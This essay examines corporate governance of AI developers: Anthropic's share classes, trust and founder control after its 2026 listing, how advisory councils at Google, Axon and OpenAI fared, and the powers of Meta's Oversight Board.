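Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and submitted *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the final price was $83, above the company's announced range of $70 to $78. The sale of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing holders who sold shares. It was the largest initial public offering on record, excluding the extra shares that underwriting banks may sell. SpaceX had raised $85.7 billion in June with those extra shares included. Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17* describes a separate, conditional sale of $26 billion of non-voting stock to industrial partners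 at the offering price.

The company has five classes of stock, which divide money from votes:

| Class | Main holders | Economic rights | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | Yes | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain matters only |
| F | Founder LLC, the founders' company (one share) | None | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including directors whom the trust does not elect |
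| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes most of the directors |

Class F is the most important addition. Each of Anthropic's seven founders still has a vote in Founder LLC, so any four can direct the Class F votes, which make up 50.1 per cent of the general vote. New Class A shares do not dilute this power, and the founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their stock. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent. If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the votes of Class A holders.

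The share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders keep the whole 50.1 per cent. If only three were left, two of them could direct it.

The trust's majority and the founders' 50.1 per cent apply to different votes, so they should not be added together, as Popular AI warns. The founders cannot use Class F to choose the trust's directors, and the trust generally has no vote on other stockholder business. Together, though, the founders and the trust elect the entire board, so even an investor who bought every Class A share could not choose a director against their wishes.

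Class E also gives employees a formal role. According to thezvi, its votes are almost entirely in proportion to the stock that employees have pledged to charity, so those who have given up the most money have the most say. At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, employees who opposed the board stood to lose a lucrative share sale if the company collapsed.

### Who wins a split over a delayed release

The Tech Portal attributes four of the seven board seats to the trust, without conditions. Thezvi agrees that the trust's directors form a majority but calls one of their seats "trickier" than the others. Press accounts describe a consent role for the board's nominating committee, which recommends candidates. That role is unconfirmed but could decide a close vote.

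Suppose managers want to release a model next week, although its safeguards still fail against some attackers. Three directors chosen by the trust want to wait three months, while three chosen by other stockholders want to go ahead. Managers normally handle releases, so the directors who favour waiting have to pass a resolution to stop this one. Under Delaware's default rule, they need a majority of the directors at the meeting.

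| The seventh seat | Vote on the delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The trust fills it alone, and its choice votes with the trust's other directors | 4 to 3 in favour | Delay |
| The nominating committee must agree to the trust's choice, and somebody acceptable to both holds the seat | 3 to 3 before the seventh director votes | The seventh director decides |
| Nobody holds it | 3 to 3 | The chief executive breaks the tie |

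On the first reading, if the trust loses a vote because one of its four directors sides with the managers, it can also remove that director, elect someone more cautious and ask the board to vote again. On the second reading, it would be more hesitant to do so, because removing the seventh director would leave the board tied and the trustees would need the committee's consent to fill the vacancy.

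Amodei's casting vote comes from the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026. Loops notes that he can use it only while he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the decision. His Class A holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, but under Delaware's PBC rules owning stock does not by itself create a conflict when directors balance the company's interests. Loops also expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before listing, so he may no longer have the casting vote. That would make little difference here, because a tied resolution fails and managers who had planned to release the model could still do so.

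The founders could easily be the ones who want to delay a model while the directors chosen by the trust want to release it. The founders left OpenAI together partly over how to build AI safely, and the trust has chosen executives from large companies. If Amodei wanted to wait and the trust's directors wanted the revenue, he could decline to release the model, and the directors would have to order him to release it or find a new chief executive. So a delay is easier to get when the founders want it than when the trust does.

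Directors will not necessarily vote with whoever chose them. They all owe Anthropic the same duties and must use their own judgement, so a director elected by the trust cannot treat its advice as an order. The trustees can remove a director who disagrees with them, but they cannot adopt board resolutions themselves.

### The safety committee and the nominating committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. KSL reported that its members were Narasimhan and Liddell when the company filed its prospectus. If loops is right about Liddell, the trust chose both, which connects it more closely to safety work than its right to elect directors might suggest. OpenAI's committee can stop a release, but KSL does not describe Anthropic's as having that power.

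The committee has two members, so it can easily deadlock. Neither Narasimhan nor Liddell is an AI researcher, so they will depend heavily on the staff whose work they review, or on outside experts. By contrast, a professor of machine learning chairs OpenAI's committee.

Nasdaq usually expects a listed company to have independent directors oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust, which exists to keep the board independent, elects most of the directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee.

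Her place on the committee matters a good deal if the committee must also consent to one of the trust's directors, because she, as the company's president, would then help decide whether the trust had a working majority over her and her brother. If the committee only recommends candidates for the three seats that the founders can fill anyway, her place matters little. As one member of the committee, she could not necessarily block a candidate alone.

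### When the founders leave

Class F will outlast many changes of management but will eventually end, while Class T has no expiry date. Once Class F ends, Class A holders will elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, and the trust will have more influence over board elections than any other single party.

KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. A hostile bidder would need more than one annual election to replace the board. But a staggered board also responds slowly to stockholders who have good reason to want a change.

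This could affect the trust as well. Under Section 141(k) of the Delaware Code, stockholders can remove members of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. If that default covered the trust's directors, the trustees could not dismiss a director for being too relaxed about a release and would have to wait for the director's term to end. Anthropic can avoid this by continuing to allow the removal of Class T directors without cause. The trust's influence after the founders leave will depend heavily on whether it does.

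The prospectus also discusses what would happen if Class T stock passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit, but this is modest protection. The new holder could elect directors who cared mainly about revenue, and the safe harbour would probably protect those directors.

### Whether stockholders can override the trust

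Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most changes to the trust, but it also wrote "failsafe" provisions that let large enough supermajorities of stockholders alter the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It reasoned that a new design might have faults and that the company should be able to correct them. The required majorities rise as the trust gains board seats, because Anthropic expected that by then it would have more experience with the design and the stakes would be higher.

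The charter that loops examined does not contain the power to override the trustees. It lets the trust's stock convert into ordinary shares only if the trust and supermajorities of several share classes agree. Loops infers that the override power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public on 7 October 2026. A separate voting agreement, which seems to bind the trust and might restrict which directors it can elect, was not public either. Loops thought the listing might make both agreements public.

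Class F makes the size of the supermajority more important. If the vote counts the founders' share in the usual way, public investors can never override the trust alone, since they hold at most 49.9 per cent. The founders would start with 50.1 per cent, so they would need only a third of the Class A votes to reach a two-thirds majority, or 70 per cent of them to reach 85 per cent. These thresholds are illustrations, not Anthropic's own figures. The seven founders already have some of the Class A votes, because they also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including certain options.

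Thezvi reads the prospectus as giving the founders and employees together the power to overrule the trust. On that reading, this power has shifted from investors, who might want more profit, towards the people who run the company. The shift makes it harder for outside investors to abolish the trust to speed up a release. But it also makes it easier for the founders to overrule the trust, because they would need only their own staff's support, even though supervising them is part of the trust's job.

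*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* predates the listing, but its main complaint still applies. It argued that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Publishing the trust agreement would answer much of this complaint with little downside. The voting agreement is just as important, because a right to elect four directors gives the trust much less power if it has already promised whom to elect.

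### Pressure from the market

Anthropic warned investors that it might put its mission first. In the filing, it acknowledged that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as it took to be confident that the systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

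Thezvi is less impressed by the prospectus itself, which he thinks plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He concludes that the company will not slow frontier development unless its competitors do too.

The listing also made it much easier for investors to challenge how the board balances its duties. Before it, they needed 2 per cent of the stock to sue, worth more than $19 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. They now need $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. Most suits would probably fail because of the safe harbour, which Anthropic described to investors in its filing, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* Directors may still be aware that the people newly able to sue them are investors, who are more likely to object to a delay than to a hasty release.

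Anthropic's financial commitments may put more pressure on it than its stockholders do. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and almost $70 billion of that is due within a year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it received the listing proceeds, so it could afford a delay of some months. A longer delay would be harder because meeting those commitments depends on revenue continuing to grow.

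Google and Amazon, two of Anthropic's largest suppliers, also own stakes in the company worth more than $100 billion each. They can't vote in board elections because their Class N stock has no general vote. Microsoft had no vote for OpenAI's directors either, but OpenAI could not operate without Microsoft's servers. The trust doesn't free Anthropic from similar dependence on its suppliers.

### Disinterested choosers and their critics

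The best argument for the trust is that the trustees who elect directors gain nothing from a higher share price. Investors can be expected to replace directors who cost them money, whereas the trustees can reward a director for turning down revenue. The trustees can also replace a director because they think someone else would do the job better, without convincing a court that a release breached anybody's duty or waiting for it to cause harm.

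The directors the trustees choose have full authority and ordinary legal duties. They can see the company's papers, question its staff and give orders to its chief executive. This avoids the problem at Ben & Jerry's, where independent directors controlled the social mission while the parent company controlled the chief executive and the money. If the trustees and Anthropic's managers disagree, they can settle the matter within one board.

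Critics can fairly object that the trustees represent no constituency. Anthropic's board picked the first five, and those trustees and their successors have picked the rest. People who use Claude, work near a target of AI-assisted attacks or stand to lose a job to automation have no vote. One reply is that the public has no obvious way to elect anyone, and that a trustee elected by customers or staff would bring their interests into a body designed to have none. That is a good reason to keep investors and employees from controlling the trust, but not a reason for trustees to choose every new trustee, or to consult the company but not the public. An outside body could nominate one of the five trustees without giving that person any stake in Anthropic's profits.

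The objection about speed is more practical. The trustees cannot stop a release, and replacing directors takes time, whereas a company can release a model in an afternoon. The trustees might not hear of the danger until after the release. Anthropic designed the trust for extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders have good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, rather than for daily decisions. Directors who know that the trustees care about these risks may delay a model without being told to. That is plausible, but an extreme event could also begin with a single release, and OpenAI's committee has a better means of stopping one.

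The founders' power is the hardest objection to answer. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports the prospectus's warning that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other stockholders. The trust's interests may also differ from the founders'. The founders run the company, hold stock worth about $140 billion at the offer price and can fill every board seat that the trust cannot. Anthropic describes them as especially well equipped to protect its mission, and their record gives this some support, since they have stayed together for more than five years and pledged most of their wealth to charity. As long as the founders remain cautious, Class F adds a second defence against investors who want faster releases.

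But the trust is most useful if the founders stop being cautious, and Class F would then work against it. The trustees could still elect four directors who would stand up to Amodei, provided they had filled all four seats, no committee could refuse the fourth, and the founders and staff lacked the votes to take that power away.

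## What advisory councils without a vote have changed

Anthropic's trustees can back their advice by changing the board, but an ordinary advisory council has no such power. Its advice matters only if the company asks for it, supplies the facts and acts on the answer. That process can easily fail, as it has at Google, OpenAI and Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. Axon and OpenAI have also changed products on their advisers' advice.

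### How a sound warning gets lost

Advice passes through four steps. The company refers a question to the council and gives it the facts, the council reaches a view, and management acts on it. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps went well, the chance that a warning changes the decision is the product of all four:

*P(decision changes) = P(referred) × P(informed) × P(sound view) × P(acted on)*

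Suppose a developer plans to release a companion chatbot that will make some lonely users lonelier. The numbers in this example are invented. There is a 60 per cent chance that managers refer the chatbot to the council before its release, and a 50 per cent chance that they then share the relevant test results. The council has an 80 per cent chance of reading those results correctly, and management has a 40 per cent chance of delaying the release if the council objects. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 9.6 per cent chance that the council's review delays the harmful release.

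| Reform | Step it improves | Invented change | Chance that the decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 9.6% |
| A written list of decisions the company must refer | Referral | 60% to 95% | 15.2% |
| A right to see test results and question staff | Facts | 50% to 90% | 17.3% |
| Better experts with more time | View | 80% to 95% | 11.4% |
| Published advice and a duty to reply | Action | 40% to 70% | 16.8% |
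| A veto | Action | 40% to 100% | 24.0% |
| The first three reforms together, with no veto | Referral, facts and view | As above | 32.5% |

A veto helps more than any other single reform, but in 76% of cases the process fails before the council has a sound objection to enforce. A council with the first three reforms and no vote does better than one with only a veto. Better experts add little here because the council was already likely to be right once it had the facts.

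The steps also affect one another. Managers who know that a council can block them may refer fewer questions to it and share less information. If a veto cut the first two probabilities to 40 per cent each, the chance of stopping the release would be only 12.8 per cent, barely better than with no reform. The example also leaves out mistaken warnings, which a veto would make binding too.

### Google's council of 2019

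Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council never began its work. When Google announced the council in March 2019, it planned for eight outside members to meet four times that year and advise on difficult questions under the company's AI principles, such as the use of facial recognition.

The dispute over Google's advisory council was about its members, who included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James, mainly over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, announced on Twitter that he would not serve. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, lists it among several failures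 that show how hard such bodies are to design.

Google's staff had no formal say over the council, yet they got it closed faster than most stockholders could remove a director. Companies often set up councils to hear from people who disagree with one another, and James's views were common among American conservatives. But a council has no legal standing of its own, so a company can close it as soon as one member becomes an embarrassment. If a director became unpopular, the company would have to replace that director and keep the board.

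### Axon's ethics board and face recognition

Axon's AI ethics board lasted about four years and had much more influence. Its members came from AI, computer science, privacy, law enforcement, civil liberties and public policy, according to *Axon Ethics Board members resign* (Henriquez, 2022). Henriquez counts 13 members, while Schuett and colleagues count 11. The board advised Axon on the ethics of its products and held two formal meetings a year. Members received $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, supplied the staff, and its director, Barry Friedman, chaired the board.

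In 2019, the first report from Axon's AI ethics board found face recognition too unreliable for body cameras, and Axon agreed not to add it. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, said the technology "raises serious ethical concerns" and had technical limitations on body cameras, in a statement quoted in Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025).

Axon's decision is the clearest case of a council without a vote changing an AI product. The company had a commercial reason to consider the feature, but publicly gave it up after the advisers objected. The advice was fairly easy to accept because the feature did not yet work well.

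Axon kept to the decision for six years. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes this as a limited trial of feasibility and functionality. According to Malwarebytes, the software compares the faces of people within roughly four feet of an officer with those of 6,341 people flagged in the police system. It does not alert the officer, and the police and Axon say they delete images that match nobody on the list.

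The digital rights group EFF points out that Axon continued to research face recognition throughout. Friedman told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Sentinel Colorado, that the company was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. Smith described the trial as early field research. The technology may well have improved since 2019, which would be a legitimate reason to reconsider, but the board that raised the objection no longer existed to judge whether Axon had met it.

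### The vote on armed drones

Axon told its ethics board in 2021 about Project ION, a plan to mount Tasers on drones and other robots. The board considered the plan for more than a year and commissioned a review of research on whether Tasers reduce police use of force. The review found mixed evidence. Members worried that police might use force more often if they had armed drones, and would use the drones disproportionately against Black people and other marginalised groups. In May 2022, a majority voted against a pilot programme (Policing Project, *Report on Axon Enterprise's Proposal*, 2023). According to the Policing Project's *Project ION Key Takeaways*, members took full account of the safeguards Axon was willing to adopt, but the majority still opposed the pilot because of root problems in policing.

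A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced it would develop the drones anyway. It now proposed to station them in schools and other likely targets of mass shootings, surrounded by cameras that could stream live video. The board had never considered this use. Friedman told the news site The Markup, "I begged Rick not to go public with the weaponized drone plan", and said the board's operating principles required Axon to consult it first. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that the announcement surprised the members, who had worked relatively well with the company until then.

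Nine members of Axon's AI Ethics Board resigned on 6 June 2022. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they said they had joined believing they could influence the company, and that for a time they had. Within days, Axon said it had paused work on its drone, according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022).

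The first three steps worked for the police pilot. Axon referred the question, shared its plans and received a considered answer. It then went ahead with a version that the board had not seen, so the referral failed for the use that caused the crisis. A rule requiring referral would have needed to cover any major new use for the drones, as well as "Project ION" itself.

Later that year Axon created an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which, according to Schuett and colleagues, gives feedback on a limited number of products from the perspective of racial equity and ethics. By September 2023 the company had bought a maker of military drones. The purchase did not revive the Taser drone, but it shows that Axon was still interested in drones after the pause.

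### OpenAI's nonprofit commission

In April 2025, while negotiating over its restructuring, OpenAI created a commission to advise on how its nonprofit should use its money. Its advisers included Dolores Huerta, a veteran labour organiser, and Robert Ross, a paediatrician who had led the California Endowment, a health foundation. They gathered views from community groups and reported in July. OpenAI soon announced a $50 million fund for nonprofit and community organisations.

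The commission drew on a wider range of society than OpenAI's other advisory bodies, but it advised on philanthropy and had no say over the release of models. OpenAI also had a strong reason to look generous that summer, because it still needed the two attorneys general to approve its plans. The fund is therefore weak evidence of how the company treats advice that would require it to give up a product.

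### The well-being council and adult mode

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, announced on 14 October 2025, deals with ChatGPT itself. It has eight members, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*, including Ross and experts in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction from institutions such as Stanford, Oxford and Boston Children's Hospital. They advise on what healthy use of AI looks like and on safeguards for people in distress.

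Some members of OpenAI's council on well-being and AI influenced the company before the council formally existed. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says the company consulted individual members while designing parental controls for ChatGPT. They helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and their comments changed the tone of those messages. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* says the council also informed a feature that lets adult users name someone to be alerted if the user may need support.

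These are real changes to a product, but the evidence for them comes from OpenAI. The company also drew on a network of more than 260 doctors and on the American Psychological Association for the second feature, so it is unclear how much the council contributed. OpenAI was also under pressure from lawsuits over the deaths of users, and the council's advice shaped safeguards that the company already wanted to build.

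Adult mode, a plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults, was a harder test. Sam Altman announced it on X a few hours after OpenAI introduced the council, without warning his own staff. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. The members unanimously objected that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent and that children would find a way to access them. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming an intense bond with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the members it would go ahead despite their concerns.

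The worry about children had a factual basis, because the software OpenAI relied on to estimate users' ages at one stage mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate the software would have misclassified about 12 million of them. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* likewise reports that OpenAI kept working on the feature after all eight members had warned against it.

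OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's adult-content option from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, then shelved it indefinitely in March. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) found that the option still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

OpenAI shelved ChatGPT's adult mode, as the council wanted, but several other groups wanted this too. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, describes engineers who could not stop the model from producing illegal scenarios and employees who thought the work did not fit the mission. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suggests that their objection may have been decisive. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for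 ChatGPT adult mode* gives the most weight to investors and internal resistance.

The council's argument may have had some effect. OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the product, and emotional attachment was the council's main concern. However, employees had raised similar worries. One can say only that the council's warning was sound, that management first rejected it, and that OpenAI changed its mind once financial and technical considerations and staff opinion also favored doing so.

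### Designing a more independent council

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision rules and resources. They do not recommend one model for every company. Each choice affects how freely members can disagree with the people who appointed them, and greater independence often leaves members less informed.

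A council can advise the directors, review releases, help assess risks, check the company's risk management, interpret the company's principles and receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues think advice is more likely to reduce risk if the council can speak directly to the board of directors, ideally to its risk committee. A council that reports to product managers has to rely on the people it criticises to pass the criticism on. The whistleblower role is promising because it brings in facts that managers did not select, but it works only if staff trust the council. Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams may check a model less carefully if they expect the council to catch their mistakes.

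A council's legal structure determines who can close it. Management cannot easily dismiss an outside body that has its own legal identity and a contract, but such a body depends on the company for most of its information. An internal committee can talk to engineers informally and may be better placed to influence a release. DeepMind's internal review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But its members are employees, whom a company can overrule or dismiss. In 2022, Twitter dismissed several members of its Ethical AI team, effectively closing it.

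The company normally picks a council's first members because there is nobody else to do it. It gives up some control if the council then chooses its own successors and the company can remove a member only for misconduct, never for an opinion. Pay also affects members' independence. Most members of Axon's council had established careers elsewhere, and the fees were probably too small for them to fear losing. But two formal meetings a year left them little time for detailed work. A council that had to examine each new model would need much more of its members' time, and they would then depend more on the income.

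Decision rules affect whether a council can object and how clearly. If only the company can call a meeting, the council cannot respond when members read about a dangerous plan in the news. A high quorum also makes the council less likely to speak. A recorded vote, such as the one on Project ION, prevents management from later describing an objection as a range of views.

Resources may have mattered most in Axon's case. Because the Policing Project supplied the staff, the research did not belong entirely to the company, and former members were still able to publish a long report on the drone seven months after they resigned. A council staffed only by company employees loses its files and researchers when its members resign. A company can further reduce its financial leverage over a council by paying several years of funding in advance into a separate trust, as Meta does for its Oversight Board.

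### Why a company might keep its advisers from voting

Directors have duties that come with their vote, and they usually have to consider what a decision means for stockholders. An adviser can say that a product will hurt teenagers without addressing the effect on stockholders. Advisers can also be blunter than directors, who know that a court may read their words in board minutes.

Companies can recruit advisers who would be unsuitable as directors. Jennifer Lynch ran surveillance litigation at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns against many police technologies, and sat on Axon's ethics board in a personal capacity. She could hardly have accepted a legal duty to promote Axon's success. Because advisory seats carry no power, a company can also invite teachers, doctors, police officers and their critics without first deciding how many votes each group should get.

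Keeping the decision with the directors makes it clear who has to answer for it. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* says that the council advises and "OpenAI remains accountable for the choices we make". If the council could block a product, its members might blame the directors for withholding facts, and the directors might blame the council for the result.

Advisers can also be wrong, or right only from one point of view. Altman defended adult mode by writing that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". The council's eight members were also unelected. OpenAI chose them, and most of them study how technology affects people's minds. That expertise makes them good judges of dependence but gives them no special authority over what consenting adults may read. No member represented adults who would have used the feature without harm. A binding vote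 would have let a small group with similar training decide a moral question that divides the public.

These are good arguments against giving such a council a veto, but they do not justify withholding test results from it or forbidding it to publish its advice. If the council could see the results and publish its advice, its members would still owe no duty to investors, and the directors would still make the decision.

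### What advisers lack

An advisory council's main weakness is usually that it doesn't control what it is asked about or when. Axon announced its plan for drones in schools without first asking its council members to vote on it. OpenAI consulted its council on adult mode three months after Altman had publicly promised the feature, when agreeing with the advisers would have meant an embarrassing reversal. Companies can follow advice much more easily while a plan is still private and nobody's reputation depends on it.

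Advisers also see only what managers choose to show them. In the adult mode case, OpenAI seems to have given its council enough detail in January to form a clear view, so a council can be well informed when the company wants it to be. But a council with no right to documents cannot tell whether managers have withheld the most worrying test result. The choice of members can also leave a gap. *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* pointed to an obvious one, since the company was facing lawsuits over suicides.

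A company can also use a council's reputation without taking its advice, which critics call ethics washing. OpenAI's announcement of the trusted contact feature quoted a council member's praise, but the public learned from a newspaper that the council had unanimously objected to adult mode. Companies advertise the advice they accept, so their announcements make their councils seem more influential than they are. A simple remedy is to publish all formal advice after a delay, including rejected advice.

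Directors who considered a council's advice in good faith will seldom be liable to stockholders for ignoring it, which weakens the claim that separating the board from the council leaves one accountable body. Injured users may have a better chance of holding the company liable. At least eight lawsuits accuse OpenAI of contributing to users' deaths, and if adult mode had launched and caused similar harm, the advisory council's warning could have helped plaintiffs show that the company knew of the danger. That possibility gives written advice some force that no charter provides, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer that advisers not put their advice in writing.

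### Resignation and publicity instead of a vote

Members of Axon's advisory council helped halt the company's drone plan by resigning, after their vote against it had failed to stop it. Their departure showed customers and journalists that the company's own experts considered the plan dangerous. The members do not deserve all the credit, since EFF (2022) also thanked the many people who had protested on social media.

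Several conditions favoured the members who left. Axon had announced the plan itself, so they could criticise it without revealing a secret. The drone did not exist yet, so there was still time to stop it. The nine people who left together included well-known academics whose names had helped Axon look responsible. Police departments, Axon's main customers, answer to elected officials who might have read the coverage.

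An adviser who learns of a dangerous flaw in an unreleased AI model will probably have none of these advantages. A confidentiality agreement may prevent the adviser from describing the flaw, and a resignation without an explanation is easy to dismiss. The company may release the model within days. If it publishes the model's weights, the files that anyone can use to run it, it can't recall them even if an adviser later protests.

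Quiet departures have even less effect. OpenAI's announcement of its well-being council originally listed eight members, and a later version lists six without explaining the change. The other two may have left for ordinary reasons, but if either left in protest, that protest has put no visible pressure on the company.

Members can also use resignation as leverage only once. The advisers who resigned from Axon's council lost access to the company's plans, and the council that replaced them had a narrower task. The members who feel most strongly tend to leave first, so those who stay are likely to be easier for management to work with. Threatening to resign may therefore achieve more than resigning. A company that values having its advisers' names attached to it has a reason to consult them early, which improves the referral step as well as the last one, but only if managers believe the members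 would leave.

Council members can avoid some of the drawbacks of resigning in protest if the council may publish its advice and the company must give reasons for rejecting it. They can then object to one product and still be there to examine the next. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, already has to give its government advisers reasons when it rejects their advice. An AI developer could accept the same duty and keep technical details confidential until a flaw is fixed. Neither measure would help with releases that managers never mention to the council.

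## Stakeholder bodies with votes or binding powers

Some organisations give stakeholder bodies more than an advisory role. Meta accepts an outside board's rulings on individual posts. German law gives employees up to half of the seats on a large company's supervisory board. ICANN's board must respond publicly to governments' advice and needs more than a simple majority to reject it. All three arrangements have run for years, so there is evidence of how stakeholder bodies use such powers and how organisations respond, though none was designed to control a dangerous technology.

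### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board began work in 2020. Its members, who include academics, media veterans and civil society figures, decide whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up, according to Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*.

Meta pays for the board but does not employ its members. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), Meta puts money into a trust and cannot take it back. The trust owns a company that hires the staff and signs contracts with the members. Meta selects the trustees, and the individual trustees help manage the company. They formally appoint new members, whom the existing members choose by majority vote.

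Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, for up to nine years. The trustees can remove members early only for breaking the code of conduct, not for their decisions about content, so members have more security than Axon's or OpenAI's advisers. They also owe no duty to Meta's stockholders, since their contracts require them to act in the interest of the Oversight Board. But users do not elect them, and although the bylaws require members from seven regions of the world, the board is not answerable to anyone in those regions.

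Users can appeal to Meta's Oversight Board once they have exhausted the company's own appeals process, and Meta can also refer cases. A committee of board members selects the cases, and a majority of the full board can overrule its choice. A panel of five, including at least one person from the region most affected, then drafts a decision for the full board to review. The board aims to finish within 90 days, or 30 for urgent cases. Meta then has seven days to comply unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way if it has the technical capacity.

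The Oversight Board's *How we do our work* recounts that in May 2021 the board upheld Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook and Instagram but criticised Meta for making it indefinite. A month later Meta set the suspension at two years.

The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals (Oversight Board, 2025). In 31 of the 65, Meta had already admitted its mistake and reversed itself after the board raised the case. The board's influence over other users' posts depends on the policy recommendations it attaches to its rulings.

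### Recommendations that Meta can refuse

Meta must respond publicly to each of the Oversight Board's recommendations within 60 days, but it does not have to adopt any of them. The board then checks what Meta does and asks for proof. Its August 2025 count covered all its recommendations since January 2021.

| What had happened | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence of full implementation | 60 | 19% |
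| Published evidence of partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reported progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta said it had done this, or already did it, without published evidence | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta left out or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

The board reports that Meta has implemented, is implementing or was already doing 74 per cent of 317 recommendations, although the rows in its table add up to 315 and give 77 per cent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the figure at 80 per cent of 326 by the end of 2025, but this includes recommendations whose feasibility Meta was still exploring. The strictest count, which includes only recommendations with public proof of at least partial adoption, is about a third.

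Meta's Oversight Board has much more evidence of influence than any ordinary advisory council. Meta began labelling AI-generated content after the board recommended it. It also ended its near-blanket removal of posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", to refer to people it had designated as dangerous. The board then found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word had risen by 19.5 per cent. Meta might have made some of these changes anyway, since it faced other pressures to do so, and a count of adopted recommendations treats a small change in wording the same as a large change in policy.

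In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's biggest recent change, looser rules on hateful speech and less automatic scanning for minor violations, without waiting for the Oversight Board. The board responded in April with 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Later, after two cases about faked videos of real people, the board called Meta's rules for AI content inadequate. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* noted that Meta had not agreed to many of the board's other recent recommendations on labelling.

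### What the Oversight Board cannot decide

The Meta Oversight Board's binding power covers individual posts, photos, videos and comments on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It does not cover private messages, WhatsApp, items for sale, intellectual property disputes or content that is illegal where someone posted or reported it. The bylaws mention groups, pages and advertisements only as possible subjects of future user appeals. They give the board no say over how Meta's software ranks posts or whether Meta releases an AI model. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, expresses doubt that a body with such limited authority can achieve its stated aims.

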